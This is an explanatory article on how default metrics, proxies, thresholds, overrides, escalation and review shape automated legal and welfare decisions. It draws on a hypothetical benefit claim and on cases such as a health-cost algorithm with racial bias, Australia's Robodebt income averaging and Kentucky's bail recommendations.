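# Default metrics and escalation mechanisms in automated legal and policy decisions

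## What are default metrics, overrides and escalation?

Courts, benefit offices, tax authorities and other public bodies use software to score or classify people. A court's risk tool may estimate the chance that the police will arrest a defendant again, and a hospital's may estimate what a patient's care will cost next year. A *default metric* is the measure that a decision system uses unless someone deliberately chooses another.

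Most default metrics are proxies. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that stands in for what a law or policy is meant to address, as rearrest stands in for reoffending. Agencies rely on proxies because the thing itself often goes unrecorded. For example, police have a list of arrests but no list of all the crimes in a city. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness in machine learning, calls a measure chosen for this reason a "target of convenience". *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) uses the term "target misalignment" for the resulting gap between what people meant the algorithm to predict and what it predicts.

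Officials can set aside a system's result, pass a case to someone more senior, or reopen it later. How much these powers achieve depends partly on the stage at which a metric entered the process and on who could see that happen. A hypothetical benefit claim shows the stages.

### One claim, from statute to review

A statute entitles people who "cannot meet essential living costs" to a monthly supplement. The legislature publicly debated and chose that aim but did not say how to measure it. Ines Varga, a hospital cleaner with irregular shifts, applies for the supplement in November.

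The agency tests her need with one number, her gross pay in the previous calendar month, which must be below 1,500. Policy staff picked it when the scheme began because employers already reported monthly pay. They could have picked average pay over a year or income after rent. Anyone can look up the test in the manual, but an official who joined last spring knows it simply as "the income test". Rent, debts and children's needs still matter under the statute, but the test no longer measures them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses this kind of loss as "omitted payoffs bias", which arises when people care about more than the available data reflect.

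The agency also wants to avoid paying incorrect claims. It cannot know in advance which claims are incorrect, so it uses another proxy, whether an investigator recorded an overpayment on earlier claims like hers.

The figure for Varga's pay comes from a file that employers send to the tax office. The "income" field in that file records money by the date of payment, not the date of work, so September overtime shows up in October. Database staff chose this rule years ago for tax purposes, and almost nobody in the benefit office knows about it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, uses "income" and "spouse" as examples of facts that policy owners and data managers should define before they build the system. Questions on a form can go wrong in the same way. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a case in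 which an assessor for a state care programme recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee.

October's figure is 1,420, so Varga passes the income test. A statistical model then compares her record with five years of earlier claims and gives her a score of 34 per cent, the estimated chance that an investigator would record an overpayment. Her pay varies from month to month, and past claims with variable pay led to overpayments more often. Data scientists chose what the model predicts, probably without any caseworkers present. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who described building their targets out of whatever data they had. A candidate measure had to be valid, but also simple, easy to predict, portable and affordable, and they might replace one that failed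 on any count. Sometimes software determines the target. When Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked language models to write prediction code without methodological guidance, the code often estimated the wrong quantity for the decision.

A *threshold* is the score at which the system's action or recommendation changes. Operations managers set it at 30 here because that sends about 150 of every thousand claims to staff, the most they can check. The number is stored in a configuration file, and neither Varga nor most caseworkers ever learn of it.

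When the score is 30 or above, the software proposes suspending payment until the claimant sends documents. A *recommendation* is an action the system proposes based on a score or prediction. The score gives only a probability, and a project team chose suspension as the response. It could have chosen a phone call instead, or payment now with a check later. Criminal courts similarly separate scores from recommendations. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), an assessing officer incorporates the scores from COMPAS, a commercial set of risk tools used across the United States, into a written narrative. The prosecutor bases a sentencing recommendation on that narrative, and the judge then passes sentence.

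Varga's file reaches a caseworker, Tom Reyes. His screen shows the score as a red bar, with "suspend" already selected. Under the statute, the agency "may" suspend payment, so Reyes has *discretion*, which is an official's freedom under a legal rule to choose among lawful outcomes or methods. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists "may" as one sign of discretion, along with standards that call for judgement, such as "fit and proper person".

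Two tendencies make him less likely to use it, possibly because of the screen, the workload or the fear of blame. The *default effect* is the tendency to keep a preselected option more often than one would choose it unprompted. Reyes shows it if he leaves "suspend" in place because it is already there. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies, as he would if he read three payslips that match the payroll file and still trusted the red bar over them. He confirms the suspension. Other people had already fixed the income test, the data field, the target, the threshold and the proposed action, though to everyone involved his confirmation looks like the moment of decision.

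Varga receives a letter, based on a template written by a communications team, that reads, "We have suspended your payment because we could not verify your income." The letter mentions neither the score nor the threshold, so she cannot tell that irregular pay triggered the process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman expects a statement of reasons to set out the findings of fact, the weighing of evidence, why this decision was preferable to the alternatives, and how to challenge it.

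She asks the agency for a *review*, which is a re-examination of a decision at the request of the person affected or an official. The reviewing officer also chooses a measure, usually without noticing. Checking the payroll file and the score again will give the same answer, while asking for Varga's shift rota and bank statements introduces a different measure for the first time.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces a similar real case, a California food-benefit hearing from 2020. A verification report dated 11 June showed that the claimant had been approved for $900 in unemployment benefit every two weeks. On 30 June the county notified him that his food benefits would stop. He requested a hearing on 6 July, and the food benefits continued while he waited. The county won because his countable income was over the gross income limit for a household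 of one.

### Changing a result, moving a case, reopening a decision

If Reyes had doubted the recommendation, he could have changed "suspend" to "pay". In an *override*, a person with authority replaces the system's result in a case. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) uses the word for any departure from a standing allocation rule, whether the rule is part of an algorithm or a paper scoring form. In its model of a homelessness service, the default gives a scarce place to the more vulnerable of two households, and a caseworker overrides it by choosing the household that would gain more. The caseworker has only K overrides for T periods, so using one now leaves fewer for later.

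Reyes could also have sent the file to a senior colleague with the power to waive the document check. *Escalation* means passing a case, or a doubt about the measure itself, to someone with more authority or information. The system's result stands until that person acts. If Reyes notices that shift workers keep crossing the threshold, escalating Varga's case can fix that one claim, but telling the team that owns the model raises the question for all shift workers. Offices also use the word more loosely, as when the Commonwealth Ombudsman asks staff who cannot explain an automated decision to find an "escalation path" for the customer.

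Review comes after escalation and override because it needs a decision to reopen. One case can involve all three, as when Reyes escalates, his senior declines to override, and Varga seeks review. Legislation still has to distinguish them. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal bills, asks departments to consider whether a decision that an official substitutes for the system's is open to review on its merits. If it were not, a claimant could lose a right of challenge because an official had intervened.

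### Written rules and learned rules

Varga's claim passed through two kinds of software. The income test applies a rule that people wrote, "gross pay below 1,500 in the previous calendar month", and programmers translated into code. The risk score applies a rule that software learned from past data. A fitting procedure, rather than a person, set how much irregular pay counts by finding the weights that best predicted recorded overpayments. Some learned systems, such as software that marks essays by reproducing teachers' past grades, copy human decisions instead of predicting outcomes.

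Encoding a legal rule usually involves choosing default metrics, because a statute rarely specifies everything a program needs. "Monthly income" could mean the calendar month or the last thirty days, gross pay or take-home pay. When their instructions don't specify which, programmers decide, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats this as usurping the authority to define policy. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026) give the example of payroll tax software in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*. The legal language keeps changing and differs between jurisdictions, so engineers need specialists to interpret it. The report contrasts that ambiguity with AI-driven systems, whose behaviour engineers cannot always predict even when the requirement is clear.

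When a rule is learned from data, its default metric is the target, meaning the outcome it is trained to predict. Choosing the target replaces debate about which criteria should count, and a goal that the target leaves out has little influence on the result.

Past practice can also distort the target. Suppose another agency used to phone claimants with irregular pay and remind them to report changes. Overpayments in that group fell, so a model fitted to the records will rate such people as low risk, although they would be high risk without the call. If X is what the agency knows about a claim and Y is whether an overpayment followed, the model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever the agency did at the time. The agency needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome if nobody phones, to decide whom to phone. Zhang and Coston looked for confusion between these two quantities in code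 from language models.

A language model that summarises a claimant's file is a learned system too. Its default metric may be just the wording of an instruction, such as a request to point out anything "inconsistent".

### Three arrangements

Agencies hand over different amounts of the work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman and the OPC both list uses that run from making the decision to matching data for someone else's. The scope for an override depends mainly on which of these arrangements is in place:

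- **The system decides.** Suspension begins when Varga's score reaches 30, and the letter goes out before anyone reads the file. An official can intervene only afterwards.
- **The system recommends.** Reyes sees "suspend" and may choose something else.
- **The system selects cases for attention.** The score puts Varga's file in an investigator's queue and proposes nothing about payment. The investigator can close the file at once. Files below the threshold reach nobody, so nobody is placed to override the choice to leave them alone.

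An agency's name for its arrangement can be misleading about who decides. If payment stops when a file enters the queue and the investigator opens the file six weeks later, the system made the decision to suspend payment. If Reyes has to confirm four hundred recommendations a day, there is little time to review each one, so they work more like decisions.

*Meaningful human involvement* is the legal standard for telling whether a person's part in a decision is real or a formality. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, set out criteria in its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The person must assess the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. Designing or building the system does not count, so the policy staff, data scientists and managers who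 chose Varga's measures contribute nothing towards the standard, and only Reyes's involvement can meet it.

### Correct and wrong results

Varga's claim was correct but the system flagged it, so it is a false positive. "Positive" means only that the system flagged the case, and "true" or "false" describes whether the flag was correct. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and keeps its threshold at 30.

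| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags it** | 60 true positives | 90 false positives |
| **System lets it through** | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

The system flags three correct claims for every two wrong ones. If managers raised the threshold to 50, it might flag only 40 claims, 24 of them wrong. False positives would fall from 90 to 16, and false negatives would rise from 40 to 76. Unless the score separates correct claims from wrong ones perfectly, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so whoever sets it is choosing how much of the error falls on claimants and how much on public funds.

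The agency could not fill in this table from its own files. It learns the truth about a claim only when someone investigates it, and no one investigates most of the 850 unflagged claims. False positives are easier to discover because people whose payments stop tend to complain.

The table also doesn't test whether the measure itself is right. If "wrong" means that an investigator recorded an overpayment, then an overpayment recorded by mistake counts as a true positive. A family with 1,510 in pay and 1,300 in rent fails the income test, and the agency will count the refusal as correct.

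## How does one measure become an institution's default?

Ines Varga's agency used last month's gross pay to test her need because it already had that figure. Real institutions also often settle on a measure for reasons that have little to do with how well it measures what it is meant to.

### Why institutions settle on a measure

The easiest measure to obtain is usually one that somebody has already recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that people could measure some targets directly if not for practical barriers. For example, a hospital could send a nurse to assess every patient's health needs in detail. But it already holds insurance claims with a dollar figure for each visit, so spending is likely to become its measure of need.

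A single number also lets officials rank people whose problems have little in common. Burk (2021), in *Algorithmic Legal Metrics*, uses the sociological term *commensuration* for turning different qualities into amounts of one quantity. Officials would struggle to compare a family with high rent to a cleaner with irregular shifts, but can easily rank them once they have scores of 41 and 34. An agency that can check only 150 claims needs some way to rank them. However, scoring loses context. Burk notes that in American credit scoring, a late payment counts much the same whether the borrower was careless or had just lost a job.

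Numbers help officials defend themselves too. If someone accuses Tom Reyes of favouring a friend, he can point out that the same threshold applied to everyone. *Rule by Metrics* (Infantino and Bussani, 2023) describes quantification as a "technology of distance", a way of governing strangers when personal knowledge and trust are lacking. Its main example is marking. Imperial China compared candidates' written work to recruit officials as early as the seventh century, and European schools adopted grades in the nineteenth, when education began to reach beyond the elites. But this defence covers only how officials apply the measure. Whoever chose it may still have favoured one group over another, knowingly or not.

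Many agencies buy their software from suppliers that have usually already chosen the target. Buyers don't always check how well the product works. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not easily notice this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

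Language models can now supply the default measure as well. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent was instructed to favour. In Zhang and Coston's own tests, newer models without guidance estimated the right target in only 2 per cent of healthcare responses and 23 per cent of child-welfare responses.

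Once a measure has been used for some years, replacing it breaks the comparison with the past. Suppose Varga's agency refused 22 per cent of claims last year using gross pay, and 17 per cent this year using income after rent. The agency could not tell from those figures whether claimants became poorer or the test became easier to pass. It could run both tests for a year, but it would have to pay for both.

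Industry comparisons can also discourage suppliers from changing the measure they use. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. A supplier that switched to predicting illness could have looked worse in that comparison even if its product had become better at finding sick patients.

### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

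One of those ten algorithms became the best-known case of a badly chosen proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, reported on a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes gave people with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals wanted the patients who would benefit most. They assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the supplier used the next year's medical spending as a proxy for need.

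The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The main test compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy, since doctors may miss illness more often in some groups, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. They found more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same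 scores.

The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups, though. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted spending accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other possible causes of the spending gap, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and patients' relationships with doctors.

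To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the group that the hospital would enrol automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That increase shows the size of the gap, but a new model would not necessarily close it. For a more practical test, the researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

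| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. The doctors' role in enrolment made much less difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

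The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the model's target to combine predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. They planned to build the improvement into a later version.

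New York regulators responded within days, writing on 25 October to UnitedHealth Group, which owned the algorithm, Impact Pro. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate, or to stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but it did not answer the objection that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

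A better defence of the original choice is that saving money was part of the hospitals' aim. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they had started using such programmes to manage new insurance contracts that made them bear financial risk. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable for that purpose, but reply that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase some other spending, such as primary care. Even a hospital that cared only about savings might therefore do better to predict avoidable cost.

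*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a measure. That seems too strong, because comparing the scores with a second measure, recorded illness, was enough to reveal the problem. The comparison need not require much data, either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for finding a biased target and choosing a better one, and its test on this case used 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available.

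### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme based claims for money on a convenient figure. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. It ran a pilot in early 2015, and the government adopted the scheme as a budget measure that year.

A person's benefit depended on their income each fortnight, but the department relied on annual income figures from the tax office. It spread each figure evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had declared, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales. Anyone whose figures differed received a letter. In practice, recipients now had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before.

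A simplified example shows how someone could appear to owe money even though the department had paid them correctly. Suppose a benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Leah Moss earns $1,600 a fortnight from July to December and does not claim the benefit. In January she stops work to study, claims the benefit for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income.

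| | Actual fortnights | Averaged fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $20,800 ÷ 26 = $800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $150 |
| Benefit due for 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $1,950 |

Moss received $6,500, the amount the rules allowed. Based on the averaged figures, she should have received $1,950, so the software calculated a debt of $4,550.

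If *f*(*x*) is the benefit due for a fortnight with income *x*, the correct total is the sum of *f*(*x*) over every fortnight of the claim. Averaging mistakenly calculates *f* once, at the mean fortnightly income for the year, and multiplies it by the number of fortnights. The two totals are certain to match only if income never changes.

People who claimed all year could therefore face false debts as well. If someone earns $5,200 in one fortnight and nothing in the other 25, the correct benefit for the year is $12,500, because the payment drops to zero once. Averaging the income gives $200 a fortnight and a yearly benefit of $11,700, which creates a false debt of $800. Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Someone whose income alternates between nothing and $200 averages $100 a fortnight, which removes the reduction that should apply in the $200 fortnights.

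Steady incomes were rare among the people Robodebt covered. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the royal commission into the scheme and summarised the results in a 2023 article on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had stable incomes over a financial year, compared with around 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. Of those with variable incomes, more than 80 per cent had periods when their income differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

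Deanna Amato's case resembled Moss's. She had worked full-time for six months before she became a student, and the department averaged her pay across the year. After she brought a test case in the Federal Court in 2019, the government conceded that the scheme was unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, records that the scheme continued until November 2019 despite heavy public criticism from the end of 2016. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces extracts from the royal commission's final report, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

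Income averaging predated the software. BTW Media points out that officials had already used tax data to look for mismatches. Robodebt changed how many people were affected and who had to find the evidence. An average may be harmless as a reason to look at a file, because an investigator can then ask for the payslips, but the department treated it as evidence of a debt.

### Measures that change what they measure

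Burk is concerned with measures that change the people and institutions they describe. He calls these effects reflexive and argues that even accurate scores can produce them. Averaging a person's income, by contrast, does not change what they were paid.

Lenders charge people with low credit scores more interest, which makes their loans harder to repay. Some then fail to repay because of the higher payments, and the lenders' records appear to confirm the scores. Predictive policing can work similarly. If a police force sends more officers to an area with a high predicted crime score, they will probably detect more offences there, and those offences become data for the next prediction.

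Institutions also adapt to the measures used to rank them. The magazine *U.S. News and World Report* ranks American law schools partly on student quality. Schools responded by offering large discounts to applicants with high test scores. They had little reason to spend money on voluntary legal work, which did not count toward the rankings.

Burk extends the argument to legal status. Some scholars have proposed using personal data to predict how careful each person is and adjusting the standard of care in negligence law to match. He expects that a bad score would also affect a person's insurance and driving licence, and that people would come to read it as a judgement of character. The extra costs would often fall on people who were already poor, and the resulting stress could make them more likely to have accidents. He sees a related problem with welfare scores, because officials could read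 the same number as a sign of hardship or personal failure.

*Goodhart's law* is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Infantino and Bussani quote both and add that people change their behaviour largely because they expect to be measured again.

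The two arguments differ in what happens to accuracy. Under Goodhart's law, people pursue the number, and it stops tracking what it once did. If a benefit office rewards staff for closing cases quickly, they may close them before the claimant has sent the documents, and speed no longer indicates good service. In Burk's credit example, the prediction can become more accurate because the score helps cause the default. An agency that checks only whether its predictions came true might catch the first problem but would mistake the second for success.

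Burk's evidence is stronger for credit and law schools than for legal scores. His negligence score was only a proposal, so he could only predict its effects. Feedback can also make an accurate prediction look wrong, since a family that gets help after a high risk score may do well because of that help. Whether a score makes its own prediction come true or fail depends largely on whether officials respond with a penalty or with assistance.

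He also responds to the objection that people have always lived with grades and rankings. He argues that automated scores spread faster and further, and that people more readily mistake them for objective facts. He therefore doubts that letting people correct their data would be enough. Publishing the criteria might even make things worse, by encouraging people to reshape their lives around the score. Still, he does not reject every predictive algorithm. He sees much less danger in using one to place traffic lights than to decide where to send police.

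### The case for standard measures

Agencies also have good reasons to want a default. Without the income test, Reyes might count a car loan as an essential cost while a colleague did not. The result of Varga's claim would then depend on who handled it. A common measure makes it more likely that people in the same circumstances get the same result, and it lets them know in advance what the agency will consider.

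A single measure is also cheaper to use. Reading one field in a payroll file takes seconds, while a full account of someone's rent, debts and family needs could take an hour or more. If an agency has a fixed budget, spending that hour on one claimant leaves less time for others. Burk himself expects tight budgets to push legal institutions towards scoring, and he allows that algorithmic metrics could be useful in limited circumstances.

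The strongest argument for a stated standard is probably that outsiders can audit it. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the health algorithm because it had one explicit target and a score for every patient, and they could reduce the bias by changing that target. If hundreds of doctors had selected patients by their own unwritten criteria, the same bias could have existed without any single rule to inspect or change.

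Robodebt had some of these advantages. It was cheap to run for each case, and it treated everyone's annual income the same way, so it made the same mistake for everyone whose income varied. Its arithmetic was simple enough for an outsider to check. Whiteford wrote about the averaging in 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended, but at the time he thought the agency couldn't possibly be doing it.

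## Why do officials and judges follow the recommendation they are shown?

Tom Reyes could have changed "suspend" to "pay" on Ines Varga's claim. He left it alone, and there are at least four possible reasons.

The official may have been saving effort, since accepting the recommendation takes one click and declining it might take a form and a phone call to the claimant's employer. He may have read the preselected option as advice, assuming that someone at headquarters had thought about claims like this one and wanted them suspended. He may have trusted the red bar over the payslips because it came from a computer, which is called automation bias. Or he may have wanted to avoid blame, since wrongly paying the claim would be his own decision, whereas a wrong suspension that matches the recommendation looks like the system's mistake.

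All four reasons would lead Reyes to make the same click, and more than one may apply at once. They differ in what would make Reyes less likely to follow the recommendation.

| Mechanism | He should follow it less often if... |
|---|---|
| Effort saved | declining is as quick as accepting |
| Default read as advice | he learns that nobody chose the preselected option on purpose |
| Automation bias | the same recommendation comes from a colleague |
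| Protection from blame | following it would no longer excuse a mistake |

An agency that misjudges why officials follow recommendations may choose the wrong remedy. For example, shortening the form for declining a recommendation won't do much to change the behavior of an official who is afraid of being blamed.

### How strong are defaults?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, where *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. If half of people pick an option when it is not preselected, an effect of this size would raise that share to about 77 per cent when it is.

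Results varied a lot between studies. Defaults had more influence when people took them as a sign of what the designer recommended, which supports the advice explanation. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* found a similar average of 0.58 from 14 results, though the confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 1.00. It classed defaults as working through effort but did not test whether they do.

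These averages may be too high because of publication bias, which occurs when journals prefer studies that find an effect and the others stay unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of studies on *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. After they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

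The estimate for nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which include defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. An effect of 0.12 would raise the 50 per cent in the example to only about 55 per cent. But the evidence on this category was inconclusive, so the paper's title goes further than its findings on defaults. When the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the odds were about three to one in favour of a real effect.

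*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputed the original analysis. Trials outside universities also point to smaller effects. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison between journal articles and 126 randomised trials by two "nudge units", teams that test such changes on a large scale. The nudges in the journal studies raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 in the units' trials. Those figures cover nudges of every kind, so they don't isolate the effect of defaults.

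Defaults probably influence people, but by an uncertain amount, and this research provides little evidence about officials. Much of it concerns choices about food, health, money or the environment, whereas Reyes is deciding about someone else's income and has handled many similar claims. A default might influence him less because of his experience, or more because he has a queue of four hundred files.

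### Do officials trust the computer too much?

Judges do not seem to simply follow the recommendations they are shown. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk tools in criminal courts and found no sign that judges over-rely on them. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a common American pretrial tool, 70 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that a risk tool's influence declined over time, whereas it would have grown if judges were becoming complacent.

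Judges also differ widely in how often they follow recommendations. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who departed from the tool often did so because they gave more weight to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge.

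Caseworkers have less independence than judges, so they might behave differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants the same advice but attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, contrary to what automation bias predicts, and the result held in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants.

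In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept advice when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. An agency that looked only at its overall acceptance rate could miss it. If Reyes accepted 80 per cent of recommendations to suspend migrants' payments and 40 per cent of the others, the overall rate might look like healthy scepticism.

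The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's fraud algorithm had used dual nationality as a sign of risk, as Niu (2026) recounts in *The Chancellor Trap*. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, so the result may not hold at other times. The Virginia study gives some reason for concern, because judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants, though they were more lenient on the basis of age, employment or marital status.

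### A new recommendation in Kentucky

The best evidence on blame comes from Kentucky, where judges had risk scores before they had recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this sequence to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

After an arrest, a pretrial officer scored the defendant with twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points, and having no verified local address added two. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the points.

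From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the risk score. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature wanted to reduce the jail population, and its cutoff was much more lenient than judges' existing practice. About 90 per cent of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 per cent. A cutoff that matched existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

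Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk cases as a comparison group because their recommendation never changed. Relative to this group, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, an increase of about half.

She then looked at cases close to the cutoff. A defendant with 13 points poses almost the same risk as one with 14, but after the law only the first carried a recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were now 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the law. Judges had always heard "moderate" for defendants below the cutoff and "high" for those above it, and defendants just above it more often had a felony conviction. That leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an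 increase of about 40 per cent over the 16 per cent of cases with 14 points in which judges granted lenient bail.

The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could reflect judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges reacted to the label the same way before and after the law, they were using it in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9) before it.

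Let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" at the upper cutoff, and *R* the effect of the recommendation, both in percentage points. Since 20 per cent of cases gained the label as well as the recommendation,

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*.

The older gap of 6.5 points limits *L* to 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. *R* must therefore be between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30 to 40 per cent increase in lenient bail for these marginal cases. This range is less precise than it looks, because Albright had less than three months of pre-law data.

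### Why the result points to blame

If a recommendation only informs judges about risk, this one should have done almost nothing, because most of them already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it changed what a mistake would cost them. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

*p* × *c* > *q* × *k*.

Here *p* is the chance that a defendant released on lenient bail is rearrested or misses court, and *c* is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. If the judge sets money bail instead, *q* is the chance that it keeps the defendant in jail, and *k* is the downside for the judge of having detained someone.

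Suppose *p* is 0.2, *c* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *k* is 3. The judge's expected loss is 2 for lenient bail and 1.5 for money bail, so she sets money bail. If a law then recommends leniency, *c* falls to 7 because the judge can say she followed the law. The expected loss for lenient bail drops to 1.4, which makes it the safer choice for her even though the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

Even before they see a recommendation, judges risk more blame for a mistaken release than for a mistaken detention, because the public can see when a released defendant commits a crime but never learns whether a detained one would have behaved, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed. Albright told McKay that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

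Albright also checked misdemeanours with a risk score of zero, about 7 per cent of the total. Judges could tell that these defendants were low risk without seeing the risk level, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66 per cent.

This evidence weakens the information explanation more than it supports the blame explanation. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature rather than to protect their reputations. Judges also had to give a reason for declining it, which took slightly more effort than before, and Albright did not test the effect of effort separately. The recommendation could even have given judges some information. The "moderate" label has no stated probability, so a judge might have inferred from the law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than she had thought, though this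 would not easily explain the zero-score cases.

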